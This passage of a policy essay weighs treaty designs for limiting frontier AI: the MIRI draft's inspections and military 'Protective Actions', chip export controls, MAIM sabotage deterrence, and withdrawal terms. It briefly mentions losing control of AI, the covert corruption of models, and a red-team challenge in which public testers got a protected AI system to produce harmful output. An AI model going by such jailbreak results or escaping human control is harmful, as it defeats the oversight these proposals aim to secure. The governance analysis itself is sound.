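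This permission reflects what models could do in August 2025, when Scher and colleagues thought that running them did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. They acknowledge that if a model could cause a catastrophe or substantially automate AI research, a treaty would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive checks. Developers now plan for the possibility of substantially automated AI research, as Anthropic's 14-day wait shows. The draft's ban on research would also cover research done by AI agents, but inspectors would have to pick it out from millions of ordinary requests, which is the hardest task in monitoring chips.

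Other proposals limit deployment directly. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has suggested capping training at 10²⁷ operations and inference at 10²⁰ operations per second. About 100,000 H100s running at full speed would reach the inference cap, so it would restrict only very large deployments.

### Penalties for members and outsiders

Under the MIRI draft, a member that suspected another of cheating could respond in several steps:

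1. It tells the suspect, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain.
2. It asks the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. If the Council agrees, the suspect has to admit inspectors within 24 hours.
3. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up chips or call for sanctions.
4. As a last resort, a member can take "Protective Actions", which range from hacking an AI project to seizing chips or bombing a data centre.

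The weak point of the MIRI draft is its consensus rule, which would let either the United States or China alone block an inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had broken the treaty. Blocking a chemical weapons inspection, by contrast, takes a three-quarters vote. The Council's procedures could work against a smaller country, but against each other the United States and China would have to rely on their own intelligence agencies, sanctions and, in the end, force. The treaty therefore depends more on the threat of attack than its list of milder penalties suggests.

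Members would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression or retaliate for it. A government that had lost a data centre to an air strike seems unlikely to keep that promise. The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft appeals to the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not obviously an armed attack. The draft allows attacks even on states that never joined and so never accepted its rules.

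As a more ordinary penalty, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the treaty. A country could buy both by joining and accepting inspections, though the Council would have to approve each sale of chip-making machines.

### Denying chips to a rival

The United States already withholds chips from China without China's consent. It began restricting sales of advanced AI chips in October 2022, and it tightened the rules again on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the main changes:

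- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries.
- They also need one for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials see a risk of diversion, although many American-owned buyers are exempt.
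- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a design from an unapproved company is not a restricted AI chip.

Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported that the data-centre requirement would take effect after 90 days. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, said the rule should stop companies from getting around shipment limits by renting chips in third countries. Renting is especially important for deployment because a company can run a model for millions of users on rented chips.

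Some chips still reach China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips there in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that American officials have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major buyer of Nvidia chips, since 2024 as part of an inquiry into suspected diversion. By November 2026, members of Congress were examining whether officials had mishandled the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

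China also makes its own chips. In June 2025 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia sells. The controls also cover chip-making equipment, which makes it harder for China to catch up. But they give Chinese companies a strong reason to buy domestic chips, even when those chips are worse. If China builds a full supply chain of its own, the United States will lose this means of enforcement, and there will be more factories to monitor under any future treaty.

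Withholding chips limits how much AI a state can run but does little to control what the state uses it for. If each chip runs 20 AI agents, as assumed earlier, the smuggled chips in the middle estimate could run 2.8 million agents. If large models ran at a fifth of the assumed speed, the chips could still run 560,000, more than enough for a secret research programme or a campaign of cyberattacks.

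The controls also give China no reason to limit its AI, because keeping a limit would not restore its access to American chips. Under the MIRI draft, a state could end similar controls by joining the treaty. The United States could make China a comparable offer, but it would then have to allow chip sales to its main rival, which many in Washington oppose for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

### The threat of sabotage

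In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a harsher way to constrain a rival. They argued that if one great power tried to build a superintelligence that could dominate the others, the others would threaten to sabotage the project. If every great power could sabotage the others' projects, none could safely bid for dominance. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD) in nuclear strategy.

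Unlike MAD, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM would stop a project before it succeeds. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes how the sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and the secret corruption of a model to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. The threat alone might make states restrain their own developers.

Sabotage can deter a cheater that ordinary retaliation cannot. In the repeated game with R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, a prize of T = 50 was too large for even certain detection to deter. Suppose that sabotage can stop the cheater before it collects the prize, and that cooperation ends either way. A successful cheater gets 50 now and 9 from all later rounds, for a total of 59. A cheater whose project is wrecked gets 10, and a state that keeps the limit gets 30. If sabotage works with probability z, cheating does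 not pay when

10z + 59(1−z) ≤ 30,

or when z is at least about 59%.

That result depends on the state having something to lose. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, objected that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. In the example, restraint is worth 30 only because both sides are cooperating. Without an agreement to preserve, stopping might also be worth 10, and the state might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat is useful even against a determined state. The state would have to spend money and time protecting its project, it might choose less dangerous research methods, and it would reveal its intentions by continuing. They doubt that any state would continue whatever the consequences. Still, the threat seems most useful as support for an agreement,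 and Hendrycks and Khoja see it as a path towards one.

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no equivalent of a missile launch. A rival can move towards superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the red line at "intelligence recursion", or fully autonomous AI research. They add that a line can deter without being precise. For example, American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no enemy has tested how destructive it would have to be.

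Full autonomy is still an awkward place to draw a line, because a company could keep one engineer to approve every experiment, much as an army could keep one operator to approve every drone strike. Rivals may also have too little time to respond. David Abecassis, a co-author of the MIRI draft, argues that a fully autonomous process might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months or years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if those projections proved wrong.

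**Hidden or dispersed sites.** MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) traces the idea of enforcement by air strike to a 2023 article by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. It identifies the crucial assumption that outsiders can monitor progress and interrupt it before it becomes dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney doubt this because developers could spread training across many places, move it underground, or rebuild what an attacker destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, that most AI companies have weak security, and that fixing either problem would slow a developer down.

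Their reply is fairly convincing for frontier training, but much less so for deployment. A copy of the model kept elsewhere would survive an attack on the data centre, and a small hidden site could run it. Sabotage might stop a state from using a million agents to build the next model, but it could not reliably enforce a ban on a particular use.

Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, which would make their threat of sabotage not credible. Poor intelligence could also lead to an attack on a harmless project. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race itself creates these dangers, and that states could reduce them by agreeing on steps of escalation, communicating better and using inspections. They expect governments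 to tolerate sabotage more as they understand what superintelligence could do.

Past cases offer limited support for these plans. Hendrycks and Khoja, like the MIRI draft, compare their plan with efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Those efforts included the Stuxnet cyberattack, reportedly carried out by the United States and Israel, and air strikes by both countries in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them, so each would have to be far more cautious about attacking the other.

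### How much a breach might be worth

The case for taking such risks depends on what a successful cheater could gain. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need, and counts a model as able to complete the task if it succeeds half the time. If a cheater started level with its rival and kept up this pace while the rival stood still, after m months it could complete tasks 2^(m/3.6) times as long as its rival could.

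| Length of undetected breach | Lead in task length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times |
| 24 months | About 100 times |

The tenfold figure rests on generous assumptions. The whole industry produced the trend using a rapidly growing number of chips, whereas a secret project would have fewer chips and researchers. The rival might also make some progress within the limit. If the cheater advanced at half the current pace and its rival at a quarter, a year's breach would give the cheater a lead of only 1.8 times. METR's tasks are also mostly about software, and a tenfold increase in the length of tasks a model can handle does not mean a tenfold increase in military strength.

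The calculation fits a secret effort to build better models. A state that breaks a limit on use gains the benefits of that use, such as more drones that get past jamming, but doesn't improve its models by doing so. Automated AI research is the exception because it produces better models.

Wildeford and Delaney give several reasons to expect smaller advantages. Progress has so far come without sudden jumps, and they estimate that China is only about six months behind the United States. A country that falls behind might steal its rival's model. Nuclear weapons would probably still deter an attack by a state with better AI. A comment on their article argues that a short lead in time can become a large lead in ability if progress speeds up. By METR's figures, a six-month lead amounts to a factor of 3.2 at the current pace, but would have amounted to only 1.8 at the seven-month doubling time METR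 reported in 2025.

The danger might also fall on the cheater, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Scher and colleagues call a race to superintelligence "lose-lose". Suppose success is worth 50 and a loss of control −100. With a 20% chance of losing control, cheating is worth 20 on average, and deterring it in the repeated game takes a detection chance of about 94%. With a 30% chance, cheating is worth 5, and a detection chance of 11% is enough. A moderate difference of opinion about safety therefore matters as much as a huge improvement in inspections.

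An ordinary secret project would probably gain a twofold or threefold lead in a year, which would be valuable but unlikely to overturn the balance between nuclear powers. A project that had fully automated its own research could gain far more, though nobody has the experience to say how much. It would also face the greatest danger of losing control of its AI, so governments have the most reason to hesitate over the projects that offer the largest gains.

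### Relaxing a limit and leaving a treaty

Governments will be more willing to accept a limit if they know how it could end. The MIRI draft has no end date. MIRI suggests lifting the restrictions once experts agree that methods for controlling superintelligence work, among other conditions, which might take decades. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) examines how states could make such conditions workable. Finke assumes that China and NATO members have capped the computing power used in training, and that they cannot switch off one another's chips. The main penalty for a violation would then be a damaged reputation.

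Finke wants any condition for relaxing the cap to reflect the real level of risk, but such conditions are hard to write. If the cap expired on a fixed date, companies could spend the years before it preparing to race. If it ended after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep it could cause one. If a panel of experts decided, it might disagree with the governments that appointed it.

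A technical test could also give false reassurance. Finke describes one in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output. None succeeded in all ten test cases, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did within five days.

His solution is to impose the cap first and settle the conditions later. A new organisation would have five years to propose them, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the members could not agree, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. This gives researchers time to learn what safety requires, but a government that dislikes the cap could wait for it to expire, since an extension would need agreement.

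The two plans differ most on withdrawal.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| **Reason for leaving** | Extraordinary events that threaten the state's supreme interests | Extraordinary events |
| **Notice** | 12 months | 4 months |
| **Before leaving** | Hand over or disable large chip clusters and chip-making equipment | No special requirement |
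| **After leaving** | Still subject to sabotage or attack | Outside the agreement |

Finke bases the four months on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a country outside the treaty acquired enough chips to catch up, members would need to be free to respond before its data centre was running. If no outsider could catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

Finke argues that members are more likely to break a treaty that leaves them too little freedom. This is a reason to include a legal exit. Without one, a government that comes to see a limit as intolerable can only keep to it or cheat in secret. With one, it can also leave openly, which is much better for its rivals than cheating. They learn of the departure at once and can resume their own work when the notice period ends, so the leaver gains little or no head start, whereas a secret breach could give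 it a year's lead. States may also be more willing to join a treaty they can leave.

The danger is that a state will use its membership to prepare to leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and sanctions did not stop it. The MIRI draft would guard against this by limiting stocks of chips and making any state that leaves give up the means to race for advanced AI. It would also allow members to go further, for example by installing switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's chips.

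Harsh exit terms also give a government more reason to stay in the treaty and cheat, because it expects to lose its data centres if it gives notice. The MIRI terms therefore make sense only if inspectors are very likely to catch a cheater. Otherwise, Finke's terms are safer. The five countries that left the Ottawa Convention on landmines faced mild exit terms, and all left openly.
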